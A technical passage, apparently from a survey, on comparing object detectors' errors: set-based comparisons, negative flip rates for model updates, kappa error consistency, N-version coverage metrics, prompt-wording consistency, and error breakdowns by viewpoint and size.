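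### More than two detectors

DnD currently compares two detectors at a time, so comparing more requires a chain of pairwise comparisons. For ground-truth objects, this limit is easy to remove by recording whether each detector found or missed each object. Three detectors then give eight possible groups of objects, five give 32, and ten give 1,024, although many of these groups may be empty.

A Venn diagram becomes hard to read with more than three sets. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) uses an UpSet plot instead. Each bar in the plot represents the detections made by one combination of models, and a column of filled and empty circles under the bar shows which models those are. In SetMLVis, the paper's program for object detectors, clicking a bar displays its detections.

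The bars are easy to misread because each one counts only the images on which a particular set of models agree and the others do not. To find how often two models agree, one has to add up every bar that includes both. In one example, Panavas and colleagues compare five models that name the dog breed in a photograph. Two of them, VGG11 and EfficientNet, have the same average precision, and they conclude from a short bar that these two rarely make the same predictions. But that bar leaves out the images on which any of the other three models agree with them, and the tallest bar is for images on which all five agree.

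Panavas and colleagues also ran a user study comparing SetMLVis with a leading open-source program that displays results in more traditional ways. Participants successfully completed more of the model-comparison tasks with SetMLVis and had a lower mental workload.

### Why false positives are harder to compare

None of the four sets includes false positives. Detectors C and D both have an AP of 0.50, but D looks better in every way if we compare only the sets, because both detectors find 50 of the cars and only D finds the other 50. The sets leave out D's 100 wrong boxes. Counting each detector's false positives separately would reveal the problem, but would not show whether two detectors make the same false detections. Voxel51 lists even the separate counts as a feature still to be added to the plugin.

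To compare false positives properly, an analyst has to match one detector's boxes directly to the other's. Theodoridis and colleagues leave this to future work because it is "not well-defined". When one detector misses a car, the analyst can use the car's annotation to check whether the other detector found it, but two false positives share no annotation and can be matched only by position and class.

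The result can depend on which detector's boxes are matched first. For example, detector 1 might output two wrong boxes, each 100 pixels wide, with one 30 pixels to the right of the other. Detector 2 outputs one wrong box of the same size between them, 20 pixels from the left box and 10 from the right. Its IoU is 0.67 with the left box and 0.82 with the right. If the matching goes through detector 1's boxes in order of confidence and the left one has higher confidence, it pairs the left box with detector 2's box, and the right box counts as an error that only detector 1 makes. If the matching starts from detector 2's box, it pairs that box with the right one because their IoU is higher, and the left box counts as the error that only detector 1 makes.

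A false positive from one detector can also closely match a correct detection from the other. Say a car is 100 pixels wide, detector 1's box is 35 pixels too far to the right, and detector 2's is 29 pixels too far. Their IoUs with the car are 0.48 and 0.55, so at a threshold of 0.5 the first is a false positive and the second is correct. But the two boxes have an IoU of 0.89 with each other. Matching them directly would suggest the detectors agree, even though COCO's scoring treats them differently. Theodoridis and colleagues chose to match through the ground truth partly for this reason, since direct pairs may have little relation to the metric.

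In SetMLVis, Panavas and colleagues first match the detectors' boxes to each other, grouping those with an IoU of at least 0.3 in the paper's example, and then check each box against the ground truth. They argue that the usual practice of checking against the ground truth first hides differences between models, such as one finding the fronts of cars and another the backs. The four sets can also reveal that difference, so the main advantage of matching the detectors first is that it includes false positives.

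Their example with three dog detectors shows why this is useful. One detector had the most detections that no other model shared, and these were wrong, often because it had mistaken a blurry background object for a dog. The other two made similar mistakes, drawing a box around only the dog's face. DnD would leave out the background errors. It would probably count the dogs with boxes on their faces as misses, but its sets would not show that both detectors had drawn nearly the same wrong box.

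With three or more detectors, grouping by overlap can also be ambiguous. Suppose three 100-pixel-wide boxes sit in a row, each 50 pixels to the right of the last. The middle box has an IoU of 0.33 with each of its neighbours, enough to join them at a threshold of 0.3, but the first and third boxes do not overlap. Grouping all three gives different counts from leaving one out, and the counts also depend on which one is left out. A stricter threshold keeps the boxes in such chains closer together, but it also separates boxes that a person would say mark the same object.

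### Replacing an old model with a new one

Objects that only one detector finds matter most when a new model replaces an old one. The new model may be better on average and still miss objects that the old one found, and users are likely to notice those misses.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, study this problem for image classifiers, which give each image a single label. They call an image a negative flip if the old model labels it correctly and the new one does not, and a positive flip if the reverse happens. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all test images that are negative flips:

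$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{\text{images that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong}}{\text{all test images}}$$

The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a small improvement can come with many flips in both directions. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a common classifier, that differed only in their random starting values for training. Both were 78.3% accurate on the image collection ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the flips are evenly split, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of the images and corrects errors on another 5.2%.

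Larger improvements reduce negative flips but don't eliminate them. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker classifier, with ResNet-152 had an NFR of 3%. Yan and colleagues also measured what happened when they replaced a ResNet-18 with a retrained copy or a larger model. The positive flips in this table follow from the other three columns:

| New model | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
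|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, retrained | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| DenseNet-161 | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% |

DenseNet-161's error rate was more than seven percentage points lower than the old model's. But of the 50,000 test images, it mislabelled about 2,000 that the old model had labelled correctly.

A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so it has fewer chances to produce negative flips. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues divide the NFR by the value expected if the two models' errors were independent, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. This relative NFR was 30% for the retrained ResNet-18 and 25% for DenseNet-161. The new models misclassified far fewer of the images that the old model got right than they would have if their errors were unrelated to the old model's.

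Negative flips are hard to predict from the old model alone. Yan and colleagues found that the affected images tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many other images. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Across six updates, the old model's low confidence did not fully explain the negative flips, and it explained less on harder tasks. Finding out which correct answers the new model loses requires running both models on the same test set.

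### Can training prevent negative flips?

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on images the old one got right. Their version of this technique, focal distillation, gave those images six times the weight of the others. For the retrained ResNet-18, the NFR fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

The trade-off was worse when the new model was a ResNet-50. The same method cut negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92%, but the error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.53%. Positive flips must therefore have fallen from 9.28% to 6.63%, so the method lost more improvements than it prevented failures. This could still be worthwhile if new failures do much more harm than old ones.

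Averaging the outputs of many models worked better. The NFR between two groups of 16 ResNet-18s was only 1.70%, and it kept falling as the groups grew, even after their accuracy had levelled off. But running 16 networks on every image takes too much computation for most uses.

In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) studied updates that add classes. They trained an old model on half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a new one on all of them. With no measures to prevent negative flips, 9.15% of the test images from the old classes were negative flips. Ricci and colleagues attribute this partly to shrinking margins, the amounts by which the correct class outscores its closest rival. As more classes compete, smaller changes in the scores are enough for a wrong class to overtake the correct one.

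Their method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training and removes it afterwards. For an image from an old class, the correct class must outscore the new classes despite their bonus, so the model learns to separate the old class from the new ones by a wider margin. Used alone, the bonus reduced negative flips to 7.71% but made the model worse at the new classes. Ricci and colleagues therefore also trained the model to imitate both the old model and a separate new model trained normally on all the classes.

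Together, these changes reduced the NFR to about 6%. In one version, the error rate over all 1,000 classes was 32.76%, compared with 32.88% without treatment, so overall accuracy did not fall. The method requires training an extra model and tuning the size of the bonus for each dataset.

### Negative flips in object detection

Yan and Ricci tested only classifiers, but their measure carries over to detection if it counts ground-truth objects instead of images. A negative flip is then an object that the old detector finds and the new one misses, or in other words an exclusive find of the old detector:

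$$\mathrm{NFR}_{\text{detection}} = \frac{|\text{only}_{\text{old}}|}{n}$$

In the COCO experiment, replacing ViTDet with ConvNeXt would raise mAP, but every object that only ViTDet finds would become a negative flip. Replacing detector A with B would leave AP unchanged and produce a negative flip rate of 20%. The relative rate would be 0.20 / (0.70 × 0.30), or 95%, so the two detectors' misses are almost independent. Going by the classifiers above, two real detectors trained on the same images would probably share more of their misses.

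Most teams replace their detector with one that someone else trained, without training it to keep finding the objects the old one found. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines the same situation in search, where an independently trained retriever, the component that selects relevant documents, replaces an existing one. It evaluates the losses query by query without retraining either system, much as the four sets show losses object by object.

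A detector update can also fail in ways that the negative flip rate (NFR) for classifiers does not cover. If the program's threshold is 0.5, an object whose confidence falls from 0.52 to 0.48 becomes a negative flip, but lowering the threshold may restore it. The new detector may also raise false alarms that the old one didn't, such as reporting a shadow as a pedestrian. The NFR doesn't include these, so a team has to look for them separately, for example by running both detectors on images known to contain no pedestrians.

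## How much do two detectors' misses overlap?

Detectors A and B agree on 60 of the 100 cars, since both find 50 and both miss 10. Two detectors with 70% recall would agree on about 58 cars if their misses were independent, so an analyst has to correct for chance agreement to measure how much the misses overlap.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Geirhos and colleagues make this correction with a measure they call error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between two raters, to right and wrong answers. For detectors, the two outcomes are "found" and "missed". If the recalls are $r_1$ and $r_2$ on $n$ ground-truth objects, then

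$$c_{obs} = \frac{|\text{both}| + |\text{neither}|}{n}, \qquad c_{exp} = r_1 r_2 + (1-r_1)(1-r_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{exp}$ is the agreement expected from two independent detectors with the same recalls. Kappa is 1 if the detectors find exactly the same objects, 0 if they agree as often as independent detectors would, and negative if they agree less often. For A and B, the observed agreement is 0.60 and the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 0.05.

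Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain kappa more concretely in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Suppose the second detector copies the first one's result on some share of the objects, and finds or misses the rest at random with the same recall. Kappa then equals the share it copies. B's results overlap with A's about as much as if B had copied A on 5% of the cars.

When the two recalls are equal, kappa is also 1 minus the relative negative flip rate, which was 95% for replacing A with B. Kappa can be well below 1 even between two training runs of the same model. The ResNet-18 classifier that Yan and colleagues retrained had a relative negative flip rate of 30%, so its kappa with the original was about 0.70.

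### Why a kappa near zero can hide a pattern

A's and B's misses are nearly unrelated overall, but they are far from patternless. A misses mostly side views and B mostly front views.

Kappa is still slightly positive because the detectors tend to miss the same cars within each view, which offsets their opposite weaknesses between views. Among the 50 front views, A finds 86% and B finds 54%. If their misses were independent within each view, they would agree on only 53% of the cars, and the overall kappa would be −0.12. They actually agree on 60% of the cars in each view, which gives a kappa of 0.15 within each view. The overall kappa is lower than this because each detector is weaker on the view where the other is stronger.

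Geirhos and colleagues interpret a kappa of zero as a sign that two systems process images independently. The example shows that it can also result from two strong patterns that offset each other. An analyst could detect these patterns by computing kappa separately for each viewpoint, but would have to label the viewpoints first.

A positive kappa can mislead too, because some objects are hard for any detector. Suppose half of the cars are easy and two detectors each find 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each finds 45%. Even if their misses are independent within each half, the overall kappa is 0.30. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy.

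### When is kappa hard to interpret?

Differences in recall limit the values kappa can take. Suppose one detector finds 90% of the objects and another finds 50%, and the stronger one finds everything the weaker one does. Their misses overlap as much as possible, yet they agree on only 60% of the objects. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.2. If one detector finds every object, kappa is 0 however many the other misses.

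Kappa's lower limit also depends on recall. Two detectors that each find 90% of the objects and never miss the same one have a kappa of −0.11. Klein and colleagues conclude that kappa is easy to interpret only if the two accuracies are similar. With detectors, an analyst can often meet this condition by choosing confidence thresholds that give both the same recall.

Kappa is also noisy in small samples. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. With 100 cars, the interval for A and B would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.3.

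### Seven detectors in a simulated town

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured the overlap for real detectors, using two metrics that count false positives as well as misses. N-version detection means running several detectors, or one detector on several inputs, so that one result can correct another.

For each image $x$, they collect a set $O(x)$, which contains every ground-truth object plus every false positive from any of the detectors. $E_i(x)$ is the set of errors that detector $i$ makes, again including both misses and false positives. Over a set of images $S$, the metrics are

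$$\mathrm{Cov\_OD} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\frac{|\bigcap_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}$$

$$\mathrm{Cer\_OD} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\frac{|\bigcup_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}$$

Coverage (Cov_OD) is the average share of items that at least one detector gets right. Certainty (Cer_OD) is the average share that all of them get right. If the 100 cars were in one image, A and B would have a coverage of 0.90 and a certainty of 0.50. The difference, 0.40, is the share of cars that only one detector finds.

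An older version of these metrics counts a whole image as wrong if the detector makes any error in it, so a detector that finds 19 of the 20 cars in an image does no better on that image than one that finds none.

The test data came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, which generated the ground-truth boxes automatically. Nagao and Machida drove a simulated car through one of its towns, Town03, and took 2,000 images from a central front camera. They tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Three of the detectors were small YOLO models (YOLOv5n, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n), and the others were RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD.

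YOLOv8n and RT-DETR had almost the same mAP, 0.522 and 0.530. YOLOv8n alone had a coverage of 0.806, and adding RT-DETR raised it to 0.904. The table gives the results for this pair and four others. Its last three columns are calculated from the two metrics.

| Pair | Coverage | Certainty | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, SSD | 0.929 | 0.678 | 7.1% | 25.1% | 22% |
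| RetinaNet, FCOS | 0.913 | 0.749 | 8.7% | 16.4% | 35% |
| YOLOv8n, RT-DETR | 0.904 | 0.726 | 9.6% | 17.9% | 35% |
| YOLOv8n, YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 0.768 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 63% |
| SSD, YOLOv5n | 0.842 | 0.702 | 15.8% | 14.0% | 53% |

Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with similar architectures have more errors in common. The three YOLO pairs fit this conclusion, with the highest shares of errors in common of all 21 pairs, between 59% and 63%. SSD and YOLOv5n seem to be an exception because they have the lowest coverage of any pair even though their designs are quite different. But low coverage can also mean that both detectors make many errors, which the share of errors in common takes into account.

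Sharing a component isn't enough to produce an overlap as large as that between the YOLO models. RetinaNet and FCOS both used a ResNet-50 backbone, but they shared only about a third of their errors. The YOLO models' errors may overlap more because their training procedures are also similar.

SSD had the lowest mAP of the five models in the baseline table, at 0.427, but its pair with FCOS had the highest coverage. A weak detector can therefore complement a stronger one. The high coverage is probably due more to FCOS than to SSD, though. All six pairs that included FCOS had a coverage of at least 0.913, whereas SSD's other five pairs ranged from 0.842 to 0.910.

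### How false positives raise coverage

If only one detector outputs a particular false positive, the metric counts it as covered, because the other detector correctly did not output it. This can make coverage look better than it is.

Suppose an image contains ten cars, and a detector finds eight of them but also outputs five false positives. It makes seven errors on 15 items, so its coverage is 0.53. If a second detector outputs nothing, it misses every car but repeats none of the false positives, so the two detectors share only two errors, the cars that the first one missed. Their combined coverage is 0.87, even though the second detector found no cars.

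Some of the rise from 0.806 to 0.904 may have the same cause, since the metrics do not separate misses from false positives. Nagao and Machida describe coverage as the highest accuracy any rule for combining the detectors could reach. To reach it, a rule would have to pick the right detector every time.

Real rules for combining two detectors' outputs gave mixed results. One rule keeps every object that at least one detector reports. With YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, it gave an mAP of 0.581, about five points above the better of the two, which suggests that they complement each other. But with FCOS and SSD, the pair with the highest coverage, it gave 0.551, less than the 0.570 that FCOS achieved alone.

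Their advice on choosing a third detector is also doubtful. They recommend the candidate with the lowest certainty when paired with each of the existing two, because low certainty suggests that it behaves differently from them. Adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD fits this advice and gives the highest coverage, 0.947. But YOLOv5n has lower certainty than YOLOv11n with both FCOS and SSD, and adding it gives less coverage (0.937 versus 0.941). Low certainty can simply mean that a detector makes many errors.

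Every image has equal weight in these averages, so an object on a quiet street counts for more than one in a traffic jam. An image with no objects and no false positives counts as fully correct, so empty roads raise both scores. Nagao and Machida acknowledge that results from one simulated dataset may not carry over to others, and plan to repeat the work on COCO and on KITTI, a dataset of real driving scenes. Simulated cars and pedestrians probably vary less than real ones, and this could change which errors the detectors share.

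In a separate test, they ran YOLOv8n on five cameras, with the outermost ones 60 cm to either side of the centre. Coverage reached 0.903, about the same as when they added RT-DETR to the central camera. But they scored every camera against the objects visible from the centre, so a good box from a side camera could count as an error because the object appeared in a different position.

### How much does one detector disagree with itself?

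A detector can also miss different objects when its input changes only slightly. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough (2022)* illustrates this with similar images in which a detector finds three out of four people each time but misses a different person. The paper proposes measuring a detector's consistency across video frames. Methods such as lossy image compression raised consistency by up to 5%.

*LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) studies open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a user types instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. It keeps the image fixed and changes the wording of the request. For example, "bicycle", "bike" and "bicycles" should all produce the same boxes.

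Their benchmark works as follows:

1. They chose 30 classes in each of two datasets. The test images contain 4,136 objects from COCO and 3,897 from LVIS.
2. For each class, they wrote prompts with the same meaning, about six per class for COCO and four for LVIS. They analysed narrower prompts ("small bicycle") and broader ones ("vehicle") separately.
3. They ran four detectors with each prompt on images known to contain the class, and kept boxes with a confidence of at least 0.001.
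4. They matched boxes to objects one to one at an IoU of 0.5, then checked for each object whether every pair of prompts gave the same result.

Agreement is the share of prompt pairs in which both prompts find an object or both miss it. Thakur and Singhal warn that prompts can agree just by missing the same objects, so they also report a Jaccard score, which is the share of pairs in which both prompts find the object, out of those in which at least one does. The last column of the table is the difference in AP50 between the best and worst prompts, averaged over classes.

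| Dataset | Detector | Objects found | Agreement | Jaccard | AP50 gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Grounding DINO | 93.9% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 23.4 |
| COCO | OWL-ViT | 86.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 19.8 |
| COCO | OWLv2 | 94.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 5.3 |
| COCO | YOLO-World-v2 | 87.8% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 6.6 |
| LVIS | Grounding DINO | 83.2% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 29.9 |
| LVIS | OWL-ViT | 71.5% | 98.6% | 96.5% | 12.2 |
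| LVIS | OWLv2 | 90.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 5.1 |
| LVIS | YOLO-World-v2 | 66.3% | 89.9% | 73.9% | 13.0 |

The Jaccard score is useful because a high agreement rate can hide differences in which objects are found. On LVIS, YOLO-World-v2's results with two different prompts agree about 90% of the time, but about a quarter of the objects it finds with at least one prompt are found with only one of them.

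Chance also inflates agreement when a detector finds most objects. Grounding DINO finds 94% of the COCO objects, so two independent sets of results would agree on about 89% of them by chance. Its 96% agreement therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.68. The same calculation gives about 0.97 for OWL-ViT. Both figures are rough because they use averages over classes.

OWL-ViT finds almost the same COCO objects with every prompt, but its AP50 varies by 19.8 points. The wording mainly changes its confidence scores. In one photograph, it draws the same box around a person for "person" and "human", but with confidences of 0.199 and 0.087. Both boxes count at the benchmark's threshold of 0.001, but a program with a threshold of 0.10 would miss the person if the user typed "human".

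The results depend on which prompts mean the same thing, and two raters agreed on this about as often as they would have by chance. They gave the same answer for 70.6% of the 313 prompts, compared with the 70.7% expected by chance given how often each rater used each label, so their kappa was −0.004. After they resolved their differences, 306 prompts remained, and the detectors' order by AP50 gap did not change.

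A stricter test kept only the 219 prompts that both raters had initially judged equivalent and natural. The gap between OWL-ViT's best and worst prompts on COCO then fell from 19.8 points to 7.7. Some of that drop comes from having fewer prompts, which tends to shrink the gap.

### Do detectors mostly fail together?

Models share more errors than they would if their errors were independent, but two different detectors usually don't share most of their errors. In 16 of the 21 pairs that Nagao and Machida tested, the detectors had more unshared errors than shared ones. If both detectors in each pair made the same number of errors, kappa would range from about 0.20 for FCOS and SSD to about 0.72 for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n. False positives made by only one detector lower these estimates.

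The strongest evidence that different models fail on the same images comes from image classification. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On line drawings, the highest kappa was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have quite different designs. Hard images alone probably do not explain this, because the networks agreed much less with people. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with another network but only 0.068 with people, while people had a kappa of 0.331 with one another.

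Those networks had to name one object per image, and several of the tests used deliberately unnatural pictures. A detector also has to locate each object, so two detectors can differ in more ways.

Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, tested a task closer to detection. They gave multimodal language models a description such as a car whose "color is not silver", and each model had to draw a box around the right object among similar ones. Across eight models, errors had an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families and 0.63 within a family. (For two equally accurate models, this correlation equals kappa.)

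They also combined three models from different families, which were right on 65.1%, 64.7% and 51.5% of the 1,142 cases. All three failed on about 22% of the cases, compared with the roughly 6% expected if their errors were independent. The benchmark's designers chose confusing scenes, so ordinary images might produce fewer shared failures.

Small objects are another likely source of shared misses. *Detect2Rank (2014)*, which combined older detectors, found that all of them missed most small objects, and that combining three did not help. Modern detectors are much better, but an object that covers only a few pixels still gives any detector little information.

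By contrast, the two COCO detectors that Theodoridis and colleagues compared each found objects the other missed. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2023) gives indirect evidence of such differences by merging the boxes of different COCO detectors. EfficientDet-B7 alone had an mAP of 50.8%. Merging it with its close relative EfficientDet-B6 (50.1%) gave 51.4%, while merging it with a version of DetectoRS (50.4%), which has a different design, gave 53.4%. Merging all six detectors in the study gave slightly less, 53.2%.

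The larger gain suggests that detectors with different designs make more complementary errors, but it doesn't show how many extra objects they found, because merging can also raise mAP by improving the boxes or the confidence scores. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the two EfficientDets located a surfboard with confidences of 0.420 and 0.328, and DetectoRS located it with 0.993. At a threshold of 0.5, only DetectoRS finds the surfboard, but at 0.3 all three detectors do.

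## Do the differences follow viewpoint, size or another known property?

Once an analyst knows which objects each detector misses, the next step is to check whether those objects have something in common, such as viewpoint, size or occlusion (how much of the object is hidden behind something else). The procedure is:

1. Choose a property that might affect detection and that matters for the planned use, such as viewing angle for a camera at a junction.
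2. Split the ground-truth objects into groups by that property.
3. Compute each detector's recall or AP in each group.
4. Compare the detectors within each group, and count each one's exclusive finds there.

For detectors A and B, splitting the cars by viewpoint is enough, since A is better at front views and B at side views.

Size and aspect ratio (width divided by height) can be calculated from the annotated boxes. For most other properties, the main effort is labelling every object.

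### Why AP is awkward for comparing groups

Recall is easy to compare between groups, but it leaves out false positives. AP includes them, but a false positive, such as a bush detected as a car, has no viewpoint to group it by. Counting every false positive against every group makes small groups look worse than they are.

Suppose a test set has 300 cars in side view and 30 in rear view. At some confidence threshold, a detector finds 80% of each and outputs 60 false positives. If all 60 are counted against each view, its precision is 240/300 = 0.80 for side views and 24/84 = 0.29 for rear views, although it finds both equally well.

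Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, solved this by pretending that every group has the same number of objects, $N$:

$$P_N(c) = \frac{R(c)\,N}{R(c)\,N + F(c)}$$

$R(c)$ is the group's recall at confidence threshold $c$, and $F(c)$ is the number of false positives at or above that threshold. With $N = 150$, normalised precision in the example is 120/180 = 0.67 for both views. Average normalised precision is the mean of normalised precision over all objects in a group, with each missed object counted as 0. They set $N$ to about 743, close to the average number of objects per class in their test set.

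Normalising AP for the number of objects in each class can reverse a comparison between classes. One detector had an AP of 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows, but the test set contained 4,528 people and 244 cows. After normalisation, the detector scored 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows.

Ordinary AP can still rank two detectors within a group, because both are tested on the same objects. Normalisation matters for finding a detector's weakest group, or for checking whether its lead over another detector is larger in one group than another.

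### Viewpoint, occlusion and visible parts in 2012

Hoiem and colleagues compared two detectors that predate deep learning, FGMR and VGVZ, on the PASCAL VOC 2007 images. FGMR compares the image with templates of an object's outline and parts, while VGVZ relies more on texture. For seven object classes, one of the researchers labelled how occluded each object was, which of its parts were visible, and whether its front, rear, side, top or bottom could be seen.

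For each property, the table gives average normalised precision in the worst and best groups, averaged over the seven classes. Over all objects, VGVZ scored 0.302 and FGMR 0.277.

| Property | VGVZ, worst | VGVZ, best | FGMR, worst | FGMR, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.026 | 0.488 | 0.060 | 0.445 |
| Aspect ratio | 0.120 | 0.406 | 0.121 | 0.435 |
| Viewpoint | 0.187 | 0.373 | 0.110 | 0.375 |
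| Visible parts | 0.105 | 0.382 | 0.082 | 0.362 |
| Occlusion | 0.098 | 0.356 | 0.103 | 0.323 |

VGVZ and FGMR were equally good at their best viewpoints, but VGVZ was clearly better at their worst ones. For aeroplanes, hiding the side lowered VGVZ's score from 0.52 to 0.18 and FGMR's from 0.42 to 0.08. The researchers think VGVZ performs better on unusual views because it uses texture more.

For cats, the detectors differed even more in how much their scores depended on which parts were visible. FGMR scored 0.25 when the face was visible and 0.05 when it was not, while VGVZ scored 0.39 and 0.27. FGMR also did better when the cat's legs were not visible (0.31) than when they were (0.15). It worked best on close-ups that showed only the head.

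Heavy occlusion hurt both detectors, but some occlusion helped with classes that are usually partly hidden. FGMR scored 0.15 on unobstructed dining tables, 0.29 on slightly occluded ones and 0.42 on moderately occluded ones.

Hoiem and colleagues distinguish sensitivity, the gap between the best and worst groups, from impact, the gap between the best group and all objects. FGMR's sensitivity to occlusion was 0.22, but the impact was only about 0.05 because heavily occluded objects were rare. A new detector could therefore solve most of the occlusion problem and barely improve its AP. (In the 2026 study of grape leaf disease, mAP similarly hid a gain on small objects.)

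Size had a much larger impact, about 0.17 for FGMR. An earlier analysis by the VOC organisers found only a limited preference for large objects, but it used cumulative groups (all objects above a given size), which made the effect harder to see. Hoiem and colleagues used separate groups and found that the detectors missed nearly all of the smallest 10% of objects in each class.

Even so, knowing an object's size removed only about 20% of the uncertainty about whether a detector would find it. In many misses, the detector did place a box on the object, but the overlap was too small to count. Lowering the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the number of missed objects by 40% to 85%, depending on the class and detector.

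### Which viewpoints are hardest?

*Pose Estimation Errors, the Ultimate Diagnosis* (Redondo-Cabrera, López-Sastre and colleagues, 2016) extended this analysis to methods that also estimate an object's pose, the angle from which the camera sees it. The study tested four methods on PASCAL3D+, which adds 3D pose labels to 11 PASCAL VOC classes such as cars, chairs and aeroplanes.

They mainly used average orientation similarity (AOS) to score detection and pose together. It works like AP, but a correct box counts for less the further its estimated angle is from the true one. The last column of the table gives AOS, averaged over classes, for the hardest group when they split objects by visible side.

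| Method | AP | AOS, all objects | AOS, hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| V&K | 57.2% | 53.3% | 15.4% |
| VDPM | 29.6% | 26.8% | 0.4% |
| DPM-VOC+VP | 27.1% | 25.4% | 2.4% |
| BHF | 15.8% | 12.5% | 0.2% |

Rear views were the main problem for all four methods. V&K, the only one based on a neural network, did far better than the others overall but still lost most of its score on the hardest group.

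AOS does not show whether a method missed the rear views or found them and estimated the wrong angle. It also penalizes wrong angles only lightly. Angles chosen at random scored 52.2% when the annotators' boxes were supplied. A stricter score, average viewpoint precision, requires the angle to be within 15 degrees, and random angles scored 10.8% on it. Two methods in the table switch order under this stricter score, with DPM-VOC+VP at 19.0% and VDPM at 18.1%.

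The training images contain more front views than rear views, which may be part of the problem. But when Redondo-Cabrera and colleagues retrained BHF on a set of cars balanced by viewpoint, its AP rose by only 1 point.

They also found that pose estimates were more accurate on a detector's boxes than on the annotators' boxes. V&K was within 15 degrees on 58% of detected objects but only 47% of all annotated ones, because the detector had missed many of the hardest objects. An analyst who studies viewpoint using only detected objects will therefore underestimate the detector's weaknesses.

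### Separating viewpoint from size

A car usually takes up more of the image in side view than in front view, so a detector that often misses small objects can seem to have a problem with front views. Suppose a detector finds 90% of cars that appear large and 50% of those that appear small, whatever the viewpoint. If 80% of the side views are large but only 40% of the front views are, the detector's recall is 82% for side views and 66% for front views, and the difference is entirely due to size.

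The simplest remedy is to group objects by both properties and compare front and side views of similar size. In the example, the gap then disappears. But each extra property multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer objects in each. Hoiem and colleagues also predicted each object's detection confidence from its size, aspect ratio, occlusion and truncation (whether the edge of the image cuts it off), then looked at the objects that were much harder to detect than predicted.

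Pepik, Benenson and colleagues (2015), in *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?*, found that the effects of viewpoint and size were also hard to separate in R-CNN, an early detector based on neural networks. They grouped objects by viewing angle, height, occlusion and truncation, and measured mAP for each group. R-CNN did worse on groups that covered fewer pixels, including front views. It also did worse on rare groups, such as objects seen from directly above, perhaps because the training data contained few examples of them.

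They ran R-CNN with three networks, AlexNet, GoogleNet and VGG16, which reached mAPs of 51.2%, 56.6% and 58.8%. The networks ranked in the same order in every group, and all three were weak on the same groups. Yet a fourth version that combined all three networks' features reached 62.4% and was the best in every group. The networks therefore seemed to complement one another in ways that none of these properties captured.

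More training data did not remove the weaknesses either. When Pepik and colleagues resized training objects so that all sizes were equally common, mAP for small objects rose by only a couple of points.

### Rotating the same car

Generated images let researchers change one property at a time. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) started from a side-view photograph of a car. They cut the car out, recoloured it, used an image generator to draw it from another angle, resized it and placed it on a new background.

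Small rotations could change whether a detector recognised an object. FCOS mistook a purple coupe for a suitcase in all 16 versions of a foggy street, but recognised it as a car in all 16 when the researchers turned it by 10 degrees.

The table gives the share of images in which each of three detectors failed to recognise the car. An angle of 0° is a side view, and 90° in either direction is a front or rear view.

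| Car | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car, −50° | 50% | 4% | 100% |
| Yellow sports car, 0° | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| Pink smart car, −90° | 100% | 55% | 19% |
| Average over all combinations | 30% | 17% | 27% |

Boreiko and colleagues (2023) chose these rows because the detectors differed so much on them, and the rows also differ in colour and size, so they don't show the effect of angle alone. The rows suggest that badly generated cars don't fully explain the failures, since at least one detector recognised most of the cars in each row.

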